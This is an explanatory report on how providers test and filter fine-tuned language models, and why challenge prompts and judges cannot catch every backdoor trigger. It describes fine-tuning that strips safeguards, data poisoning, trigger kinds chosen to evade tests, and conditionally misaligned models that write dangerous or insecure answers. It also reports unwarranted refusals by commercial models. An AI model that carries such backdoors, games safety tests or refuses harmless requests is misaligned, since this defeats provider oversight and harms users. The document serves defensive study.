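# Testing and Filtering Fine-Tuned Language Models: Why Challenge Prompts and API Safety Filters Cannot Cover Every Backdoor Trigger

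## Fine-tuning services, backdoors and where a provider can check

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a small set of examples, so that it learns a style, format or task its developer did not give it. Several companies, called providers in this report, sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains one of its models on them, and the customer uses the new model on the provider's servers. This kind of service is called a fine-tuning API (an application programming interface, or API, lets one program call another).

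Fine-tuning can also make a model worse, so providers check the result. Before release, they send the model challenge prompts, which are test requests, usually harmful ones, that a safe model should refuse. Once the model is in use, they filter its inputs and outputs. These checks are reasonably suited to catching a model that has become generally unsafe. A model that misbehaves only under some hidden condition is much harder to catch, because a tester whose prompts never meet that condition sees nothing wrong.

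### What fine-tuning changes

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into probabilities for the next piece of text. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training the model on examples. In OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, each line of a text file holds one example, made up of a prompt and the reply the customer wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. A sample file from OpenAI pairs questions about the weather in various American cities with the calls the model should make to a weather tool.

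Training then adjusts the weights so that the wanted replies become more probable. If θ stands for the weights, and each example pairs a prompt x with a reply y, training searches for a θ that lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over the uploaded examples and p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to reply y after prompt x.

A provider can fine-tune a model without adjusting every weight. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes one way to do this, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. Only B and A are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a correction of rank 8, training sets 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

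The fine-tuning loss does not measure whether the model keeps its earlier abilities and behavior. Providers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this refusal behavior depends on the same weights as everything else the model does. If the customer's file contains no refusals, the loss does not penalize a change that weakens them while fitting the file better. LoRA does not avoid the problem, because the update it adds acts on the same computation.

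In 2023 researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM undid many of the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, by fine-tuning it on ten explicitly harmful examples. This cost about $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Ten examples also did this to Llama-2-Chat, a model from Meta with public weights. Afterwards the models complied with kinds of harmful requests that the examples had not included. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint on what the models could already do, rather than adding new bad behaviour. They summarised the work in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

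This seems to conflict with Microsoft's advice to customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That advice is presumably right for teaching a task, but removing a behavior seems to take much less data than adding one.

The same team found that training data which moderation tools did not flag could also undo the safeguards. Popular, harmless datasets weakened safety too, though less. The team tested two models from 2023, and the figure of ten examples may not carry over to current ones. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report that purely benign examples can compromise the safety of models already trained to follow instructions. They found that the success of deliberate attacks varied widely between models.

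### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. A general loss of caution, which Li and colleagues class under "safety alignment drift", can appear without any special input.

In a harmless invented example, a bookshop fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions in English, but a few training examples contain the word "heron" and have replies in French. The finished model answers in English about opening hours, returns and gift cards, but in French when a customer asks for a book on the grey heron. The word "heron" is the backdoor's trigger, and the switch to French is the behaviour it sets off. Someone who tests the model with a thousand questions that don't mention a heron will see only English replies.

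Ordinary training was enough to make the heron model's behaviour conditional, because the loss is lowest when the model replies in French to prompts containing "heron" and in English to ordinary prompts. Honest customers also rely on trained conditional behaviour. Microsoft tells them to give the finished model the same system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that they used in training, because the model might not perform as expected with a different one. A provider therefore cannot ban all conditional behaviour and has to identify the kind that does harm.

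A trigger can be a single word, but researchers have also used topics, long text templates and other things. Li and colleagues suggest thinking of triggers as a class of conditional patterns. A model can have both a backdoor and a general drift away from its safety training.

### Who may be at fault

When a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the cause may be a malicious customer, a careless one, or a third party who tampered with the customer's data. These people differ in what they know and how they would react if the provider reported a problem.

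A malicious customer wants a model that will do what the provider forbids. They write the training file, know the trigger if there is one, and expect to use it. They also see the results of the provider's tests. When a model fails OpenAI's tests, for example, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed in. This feedback helps honest customers repair their data, but a malicious customer can use it to try to pass the tests.

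The careless customer uploads harmless data, with no trigger and no bad intent, and fine-tuning on it weakens the model's refusals as a side effect. The model then complies with some plainly worded harmful requests, so challenge prompts have a fair chance of finding the problem, and the customer will normally welcome the warning.

In data poisoning, a third party slips examples into material that the customer later uploads, for instance by publishing a dataset for others to reuse. According to Li and colleagues, the most common assumption in current research on attacks is that the attacker can tamper with training data but has no direct access to the weights. Here the customer is a victim who would willingly help the provider look for the backdoor but doesn't know what to look for. The poisoner knows the trigger but has no account, so to use the backdoor they must get the trigger into the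 model's input some other way, such as by typing it into the customer's public chatbot.

To a provider, a malicious customer can look identical to one whose data was poisoned, because both upload the same file and get the same model. If the bookshop bought its sample dialogues from a supplier, the heron examples would be in its upload whether the bookshop or the supplier had added them. The provider should close the malicious customer's account, but phone the customer whose data was poisoned.

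### Four points at which a provider can check

Before training starts, the provider has the complete file of examples. Microsoft screens the file at this stage. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a job fails if the data contains violent, sexual, hateful or self-harm content above a set severity, and the customer is told which categories caused the failure. For the heron model, the file contains both the trigger and the behaviour, so the provider has them together before anyone uses the model. However, a screen for harmful content will not flag French, and the 2023 experiments had already shown the limits of screening examples for harm. Both OpenAI and Microsoft also let customers start a new job from a model they fine-tuned earlier, so the examples that contain the trigger may be in an earlier job's file.

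Once training ends, the provider can question the new model as much as it likes before any user does. OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful replies. Most outsiders have only black-box access, meaning that they can send the model prompts and read its replies. The provider also has white-box access, meaning that it can read the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it produces a reply. However, the provider cannot yet see the prompts that users will send.

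A provider may also have more than one model to check from a single fine-tuning job. OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a complete and usable copy of the model, after each pass through the training data and keeps the last three. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and deploy the partly trained model, but only after its safety evaluations are complete.

Once the model is in use, every prompt and reply passes through the provider's servers. If someone uses the trigger, the provider then has both the trigger and the behaviour that follows. When a visitor to the bookshop's site asks about the grey heron, for example, the servers handle both the question and the French reply. But this exchange is mixed in with ordinary traffic, and to stop a bad reply, a filter has to classify it quickly, often from that one exchange.

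The provider can also monitor the account over time, tracking how many jobs a customer has run, which of them failed the safety checks, what the customer changed before trying again, and what the model has done across all of its conversations. OpenAI stated in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitors usage for breaches of its policies. Monitoring over time may reveal a pattern too faint to notice in any single exchange, though it may do so only after users have received the replies.

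A fine-tuning provider has an advantage over others who examine the model because it holds the training data, the original model and the new weights. A company that downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model often lacks the training data. A customer of a hosted service has the data but usually not the weights. Microsoft, for example, does not let customers download models they fine-tune for its serverless API deployments. A provider can give the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models, see what the training changed, and then search the training data for the examples responsible.

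A provider that has all this on the day of training may not keep it. Microsoft states that it does not store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and retains only the verdict on whether the model is deployable. Customers can also delete the files they uploaded. An investigation that begins months later may therefore have much less evidence to examine.

### Fine-tuning services in late 2026

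OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and OpenAI later counted thousands of organisations that had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it. The company is now winding the service down, on a timetable it published in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning cannot start.
- Since 2 July 2026, organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days cannot create new jobs.
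- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers lose the ability to create new jobs.

Models that customers have already trained keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. The oldest, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model in the 2023 experiments), have reached the shutdown date OpenAI set for them, 23 October 2026. From January, OpenAI's self-serve platform will have no new uploads or newly trained models to check, but OpenAI will need to watch prompts, replies and accounts for as long as the remaining models run, because a backdoor that got past the tests in 2025 could still be in use.

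*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reason OpenAI gave in an email to developers. The company wrote that it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning because newer base models are much better at following instructions and formats, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

Other providers have continued to offer fine-tuning. In May 2026 Microsoft listed OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for fine-tuning, alongside open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) such as Llama 3.3 70B. That month it also opened GPT-5 to approved customers for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training favours the ones that score well. Microsoft probably offers fewer of the older models now, because it scheduled the GPT-4.1 family for retirement on 14 October 2026. It has extended deployment of customers'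 fine-tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027. Sawers reported that, as of 20 May 2026, Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, to general use on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). The company ended the waitlist and added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*). In July 2026 it released its own model, Inkling, which customers can fine-tune on Tinker (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

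Tinker's customers can download the weights they have trained, according to the research firm Sacra in *Thinking Machines monetizes open weights*. If a customer then runs the model on other machines, Thinking Machines, unlike OpenAI, cannot see the prompts and replies, and must rely on the checks it made on the data and the model before the download.

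## Testing a fine-tuned model on challenge prompts

OpenAI and Microsoft both run their challenge prompts automatically at the end of a fine-tuning job, and both describe the procedure in outline.

### How the test runs

The provider starts by choosing which kinds of harm to test for. Several of OpenAI's 13 categories are familiar from content moderation, such as hate, threats, violence, sexual content and instructions for self-harm. "Illicit" covers advice on committing illicit acts, such as how to shoplift. Others are vaguer, such as "advice", which OpenAI defines as advice or guidance that violates its policies. Microsoft tests for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in training files: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm.

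The provider then sends prompts in each category and collects the replies. Microsoft simulates conversations using the same approach it uses to test base models. OpenAI does not describe its prompts, but in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a February 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer posted a log containing the test's name, "refusals_v3". Based on that name, the test presumably measures whether the model still refuses.

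Another language model, called the judge, then usually grades the replies. In its general safety-testing service, Microsoft has one copy of GPT-4o generate an adversarial test set and another label the replies from very low to high risk. Microsoft gives its judge models definitions of the risks to look for. Its check on fine-tuned models uses the same family of built-in risk metrics, so it probably works similarly. OpenAI doesn't name its judge.

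Finally, the provider compares the failure rate in each category with a threshold. A model that fails k of the n prompts in a category with threshold t passes that category if k/n ≤ t. OpenAI blocks a model that fails even one category. Microsoft's thresholds are also fixed in advance, and customers can't change them, even if they have configured their own content filters. If a model fails, Microsoft sends the customer a message naming the kinds of harm and doesn't charge for the training run. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, so its records don't distinguish a model that barely passed from one that refused every prompt.

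### What the companies keep secret

Neither company publishes its prompts, how many there are, or the values of the thresholds.

Providers have a good reason to hide the prompts, because a customer who had them could put them in the training file, each paired with a refusal, and the model might then pass the test while still answering similar requests. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating how strong the evidence from a pass is, and an honest customer whose model fails on "advice" has to guess which advice was the problem. Hiding the number of prompts and the thresholds is harder to justify, because the benefit to everyone else of publishing them would far outweigh the slight help to a dishonest customer, who would learn how much misbehaviour the provider tolerates.

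OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations. They now need other tools for this, because OpenAI has scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### HEx-PHI, a test set that researchers share

Researchers have been more open about their tests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned away GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards and built a test set, now known as HEx-PHI, to measure the damage. It contained 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited in their policies, including malware, fraud, physical harm and political campaigning. The team at first withheld the prompts because it feared misuse, but other researchers have since adopted the set. *DataShield* (2026), a paper about finding risky fine-tuning data, reported results on it in July 2026.

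The team used GPT-4 to judge each reply. GPT-4 received the usage policy, the original request and the reply, along with a scoring guide, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a score from 1 (the model declined) to 5 (the model fully complied). The "harmfulness rate" is the share of replies that scored 5. The request is included because the same reply can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. For example, "A few hours should be fine" is bad advice if someone has asked about leaving a one-year-old at home alone.

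The measured failure rate depended heavily on the judge. After the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, GPT-4 gave the top harm score to 88.8% of the model's replies. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time flagged 10.3% of the replies to the same prompts, because it mainly detected toxic or explicit text and would not flag working malware, for example. A search for stock refusal phrases put the failure rate at 77%. It missed some harmful replies that ended with a warning that the act was illegal, because it counted the word "illegal" as a sign of refusal.

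Like a capability benchmark such as GSM8K, which tests maths, HEx-PHI is a fixed list of questions used to score a model. But a wrong answer on GSM8K suggests that the model can't solve the problem, whereas a model that refuses a HEx-PHI prompt may still be able to answer it. Fine-tuning can change a model's harmfulness score a lot and its capability score very little. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 91.8%, while its score on MT-Bench, a general test of ability marked out of 10, fell only from 8.00 to 7.46.

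Challenge prompts also differ from open-ended red-teaming, in which testers invent attacks as they go and follow up promising leads. A red team that breaks a model shows that a weakness exists, but usually not how common it is. A fixed set of prompts gives a rate that a provider can compare between models, or before and after fine-tuning, but it doesn't test for anything its designers left out.

### What a pass supports

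Suppose a model refuses all 330 prompts. Let p be the probability that it fails on a prompt drawn at random from the same source. If the prompts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^330

The probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% when the failure rate, p, is about 0.9%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.9%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. The model could still give up to about 9,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

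The bound is much weaker for a single category, where no failures in 30 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. To lower the bound to 1%, the tester would need 299 prompts without a failure in that category, or nearly 3,900 across 13 categories.

A provider can't require zero failures, because even before any harmful fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed six of the 330 HEx-PHI prompts (1.8%) when tested with one particular system message. Six failures support an upper bound of about 3.6% on the model's failure rate. With the system message that accompanies Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, the same unmodified model failed 5.5% of the prompts. A provider with a 3% threshold would therefore have passed or blocked the same model depending on which system message it used in testing, and the customer may use a different one later.

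The larger problem is the phrase "drawn at random from the same source". Qi and colleagues chose their prompts to cover the companies' policies rather than sampling them from what users ask, and there may be no well-defined population to sample from. Closely similar prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. The 0.9% figure therefore doesn't apply to requests in other languages or styles, or to requests that contain a hidden trigger.

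Rewording a request can change how safely a model responds. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models on harmful requests in five forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages, and found that a single standard wording understates how much a model's safety varies. A provider could test each request in several forms so that the result applies to a wider population of prompts, but five versions of one request shouldn't count as five independent prompts.

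### Mistakes by the judge

The calculation so far assumes that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that it catches a share s of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. The failure rate it reports, q, is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

which rearranges to p = (q − f)/(s − f). Someone who has checked a sample of verdicts by hand can estimate s and f and correct the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful version of this approach, and notes that most existing evaluations either treat the judge as correct or make rough adjustments.

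*SARSteer* (2025) measured such errors by comparing a judge with human labels on 500 replies, although the paper concerns models that take audio input. The judge labeled 43 of the 314 replies that people considered safe as unsafe, or 13.7%, and missed only three of the 186 unsafe replies. If a judge made errors at these rates on HEx-PHI, it would report about 45 failures for a model that had none. A provider could set a high threshold to avoid blocking that model, but this would let some real failures through.

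A clean result is weaker evidence if the judge misses some harmful replies. If the judge flags nothing in 330 replies, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.9% divided by s, the share of harmful replies the judge catches. The *SARSteer* judge misses so few that the bound barely changes, but a judge that caught only half would double it to 1.8%.

False alarms were also the main error in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with memory, where one set of verdicts contained 112 false alarms and two misses. Judges may not always err on the side of caution, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified labels and found that they become unreliable when replies look different from those they learned to recognise. This is a particular concern for fine-tuning providers, because many customers fine-tune a model to make it reply in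 an unusual format.

Judges' accuracy also varies by category. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit material such as violence. A result in OpenAI's "advice" category may therefore be less reliable than one in "violence".

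Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. Qi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their four annotators used the same written rules, but their agreement was only 0.607 at first and 0.706 after they discussed their disagreements. Agreement between the annotators and GPT-4 was 0.539 on the five-point scale and 0.792 on whether a reply was harmful. The simple harmful-or-not judgment is probably better for deciding whether to release a model.

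### One reply per prompt

Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model picks the most probable next piece at every step.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 replies to each prompt from each model at various temperatures. A judge sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts drew replies in more than one of these categories. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict from many replies 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

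Some of this instability came from the judge or the hardware, since verdicts changed for 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature zero. The instability was concentrated in borderline requests, especially those for copyrighted text, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable by Larsen's measure. Higher temperatures didn't make the models more compliant overall, and full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

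Testing one reply per prompt is therefore a reasonable way to estimate an average failure rate, as long as the provider tests at the temperature people will use. It tells the provider much less about any particular prompt. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, a single test will probably record a refusal, but a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Qi and colleagues tested at temperature zero to reduce randomness. This makes results easier to repeat but can miss replies that appear only occasionally at higher temperatures. Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

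### False blocks and broken tests

Customers have reported that OpenAI's test blocked harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on the developer forum, a customer was training a model to turn questions about data into a plan of analysis. When the model failed the test, the customer retrained on an earlier dataset that had produced a passing model, using the same settings and random seed, and the new model also failed. A reply announced that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the fault was presumably on OpenAI's side.

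Other customers never received a result from the safety test. *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, from October 2025, describes errors while the test was running on categories such as hate, including for one customer whose training data was unrelated to those topics. The log from February 2026 shows a job that finished training, made three attempts at the safety test over more than 40 minutes, and then failed with an internal error. Several people in the same thread reported similar failures with different datasets. When a safety test breaks, withholding the model is better than releasing it unchecked, but it leaves the customer without the model they trained.

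These anecdotes don't show how often OpenAI wrongly blocks a model. Someone replying in the February thread also pointed out a problem with repairing a model that really has failed. The obvious fix is to add examples of the model refusing harmful requests, but the screening of the training file may reject those examples because they contain the requests.

### What the test catches

Challenge prompts work well when fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals on all kinds of harmful requests. A rise like the one from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is too large for any plausible judge error or random variation to hide.

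Accidental damage is smaller but still easy to detect. Fine-tuning on two harmless instruction datasets raised the failure rate from 5.5% to 31.8% (Alpaca) and from 4.5% to 23.9% (Dolly). A model that fails 31.8% of the time has about a 2% chance of getting through ten prompts without a failure. Qi and colleagues recommended that providers run such a test after fine-tuning and refuse to deploy models that fail it.

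The accidental damage was uneven across categories, which is a good argument for setting a threshold for each one. A model that answered half of the malware prompts in HEx-PHI and refused everything else would have an overall failure rate of only 4.5%, lower than that of the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo with Alpaca's system message. In the experiments with harmless data, the damage was consistently worst for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. None of these is among the four kinds of harm that Microsoft lists for its test, although the experiments used models from 2023 and newer ones may weaken in different categories.

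Malicious customers are harder to catch, because they can train a model to keep refusing plainly worded requests. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) found that an AI auditor given only HEx-PHI detected 19.4% of malicious fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate.

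## What can serve as a trigger, and how many triggers there are

A test set such as HEx-PHI can reveal a backdoor only if one of its prompts happens to satisfy the trigger condition, so its chance of success depends on which conditions a model can learn as triggers.

### Any condition the model can compute

A trigger can be any condition that the model can compute from its input. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) treats a trigger as a function φ that returns 1 for inputs with some feature and 0 for all others. The paper studies image classifiers, but the definition works equally well for text. For the bookshop's model, φ(x) is 1 if the prompt x contains the word "heron" and 0 if it doesn't.

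*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger t together with a function g(x, t) that applies it to an ordinary prompt x, for example by inserting a word or rewriting the prompt in another style. This describes only what an attacker does, whereas the yes-or-no function φ also covers prompts that meet the condition by accident, such as an innocent customer's question about herons.

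The input includes the user's latest message, the system message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or search results that the customer's software adds. The model can't react to anything else. It has no clock, for example, so a date can be a trigger only if the input states or implies the date, perhaps by mentioning a recent event.

The model may also learn a different condition from the one intended. If the word "heron" appears in the bookshop's data only in questions about birds, "contains the word heron" and "asks about a wading bird" fit the examples equally well. Even the person who wrote the examples may not know which condition the model has learned.

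### Kinds of trigger

*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors, divides triggers into explicit ones, which are particular characters or sentences, and implicit ones, such as a writing style or a sentence structure. The table uses a finer division, which is more useful to a tester, and gives a version of the bookshop's model for each kind.

| Kind of trigger | The model replies in French when |
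|---|---|
| Fixed string | the prompt contains the word "heron" |
| Combination of strings | the prompt contains both "heron" and "Tuesday" |
| Topic | the customer asks about wading birds, in any words |
| Writing style | the customer writes in old-fashioned English |
| Date | the system message gives a date after 1 March 2027 |
| Speaker | the customer gives the name Agnes |
| Several turns | the customer asks about gift cards and, two messages later, about birds |

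Rare strings suit an attacker because ordinary users almost never type them. Requiring several strings at once makes accidental activation even less likely. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that spread strings over different parts of a prompt and take effect only when all of them are present, so a tester who guesses only one string sees nothing unusual.

A trigger based on topic or style doesn't depend on any particular word. Chen and colleagues call such attacks "triggerless" because the attacker inserts no string, but the name is confusing because the model still reacts to a condition. A style can accompany any request. Iwahana and colleagues used the styles of Shakespeare and the Bible. In a post on the forum LessWrong about detecting poisoned models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues rewrote prompts in heavy teenage slang. A test set in plain modern English would miss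 all three styles.

If a provider tests each model on the day its training ends and the trigger is a date next March, the model will behave normally in the test unless the provider puts false dates in its prompts. A test made of single requests, such as HEx-PHI, cannot activate a trigger that depends on several turns of conversation. Microsoft's simulated conversations could in principle activate one, but only if they happened to bring up the right subjects in the right order.

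The kinds of trigger in the table overlap, since a customer's name is also a string. An attacker could also combine kinds, such as a topic and a date, so a tester who has tried each kind separately has not tried the combinations.

### Counting the simplest kind

Language models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^k different strings of k tokens. If V is 100,000, a tester who tries 1,000 strings a second can try every one-token string in 100 seconds. Trying all 10^10 two-token strings would take 116 days, and trying all 10^15 three-token strings would take about 32,000 years.

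Triggers can easily be longer than three tokens. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English language models, planted a harmless backdoor in which a phrase of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies how this backdoor works in the 8-billion-parameter version. The phrase is nine tokens long, one of 10^45 possible strings of that length.

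A tester could cut the 32,000 years to about 32 by packing many possible triggers into each prompt, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token strings. This works only if the trigger still works in the middle of nonsense. People also tend to choose real words, which leaves fewer triggers to try. There are 8 trillion ways to pick three words in order from a list of 20,000 common ones, and trying them one at a time would take about 250 years. The tester may not need the words in the exact order, since Gaperon's trigger still works at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible orders.

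A tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does also has to try each string with many different requests, because a trigger that unlocks advice on fraud may do nothing when attached to a question about the weather. Pairing every three-token string with all 330 HEx-PHI prompts would take over 10 million years. Packing is also too slow for longer triggers. Testing every four-token string would take about 3 million years, even with full prompts of 1,000 tokens.

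All of this is the work of guessing blindly. A provider can also read the model's weights and the training file, neither of which requires trying the strings one by one.

### Is the number of triggers infinite?

People sometimes say that a model could have infinitely many triggers. Strictly speaking, this is false for a model that accepts inputs of limited length. The number of inputs of up to n tokens is

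V + V^2 + … + V^n

For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a limit of 1,000 tokens, this comes to slightly more than 10^5000, which is finite but far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

A condition φ divides these inputs into those that meet it and those that don't. With M possible inputs, there are 2^M ways to do this, which is also finite. Any single model can learn only a small fraction of them. A model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings, so it can learn at most that many conditions for a given behaviour. Almost all of the 2^M conditions are arbitrary lists of inputs with no pattern that a model of this size could store.

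The number of possible conditions is finite, but the number of ways to describe them is infinite because one can always add another clause. For example, "contains the word heron" and "contains the word heron, and seven is a prime number" are different descriptions, but they pick out exactly the same prompts.

Whether testing finds a trigger depends more on how often the test prompts meet its condition. It hardly matters whether the number of possible triggers is infinite or just very large, because one prompt can test many conditions at once. For example, a request in English for help with malware tests "is in English", "is about software" and countless others. If each prompt has a 1% chance of meeting a condition, 330 independently chosen prompts have a 96% chance of including at least one that does. If each has a one in a billion chance, the chance for 330 prompts is about one in 3 million.

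A tester can therefore cover broad conditions, such as common languages and popular topics, with a varied test set of reasonable size. But no feasible test set covers every condition a model could have learned, and an attacker can choose one that it misses.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Models also pick up triggers from ordinary training data. Khaddaj and colleagues pointed out that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a standard image classifier label the picture "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with its training data. Deer antlers have a similar effect in another common image dataset. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data, including language models.

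In language models, unplanted triggers often come from the way developers assemble training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several to the training data of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of that data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 training prompts taught the model to reject false claims about who invented what. The model learned to react to the form of the question as well as to whether the claim was true, and told users that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. It denied true facts less often when the researchers retrained it without those examples, or with added examples of true claims, which is good evidence that the original examples were the cause.

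Tülu 3 also reacted to vocabulary, sometimes answering formally worded questions with code that the user hadn't asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, 85% of them in a single set of coding exercises.

Murray and colleagues found similar faults in leading commercial models of late 2025. They searched automatically for prompts that caused a behaviour in the wrong setting, such as refusing a harmless request. All 75 prompts the search returned for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 caused unwarranted refusals, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Those figures measure how well the search worked, and ordinary users would see far lower rates. But when the researchers reworded the prompts, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of replies.

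A trigger that nobody planted can still do damage. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China. The security company gave it 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the system message, five times each. With no extra context, 19% of the replies contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the system message said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

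The 27.2% figure comes from one variation, or 250 replies, and with so many variations its exact size may be partly due to chance. But mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. It suggested that political training had given the model negative associations with certain words, which affected the code it wrote.

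### Conditional misalignment

CrowdStrike's suggestion draws on emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, the model may start to misbehave on unrelated subjects too, giving dangerous advice or praising extremists. Developers have tried to prevent this by adding harmless training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) showed that a model trained this way can still misbehave when a trigger is present.

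In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes through OpenAI's API. The fish and seafood recipes contained something poisonous, and the others were harmless. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to cooking, each in a standard version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to each.

When fine-tuned with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was the same as before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

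A second experiment trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. The team then added a system message telling the model to put its answer in a template resembling Python code. With this message, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and 43.3%. Other cues related to programming also triggered misaligned answers, and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern.

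Coding templates are far more common in prompts than secret phrases. A software company could accidentally fine-tune a model on a mixture like this, see clean results on general questions, and then use the model in the setting that triggers the bad behaviour.

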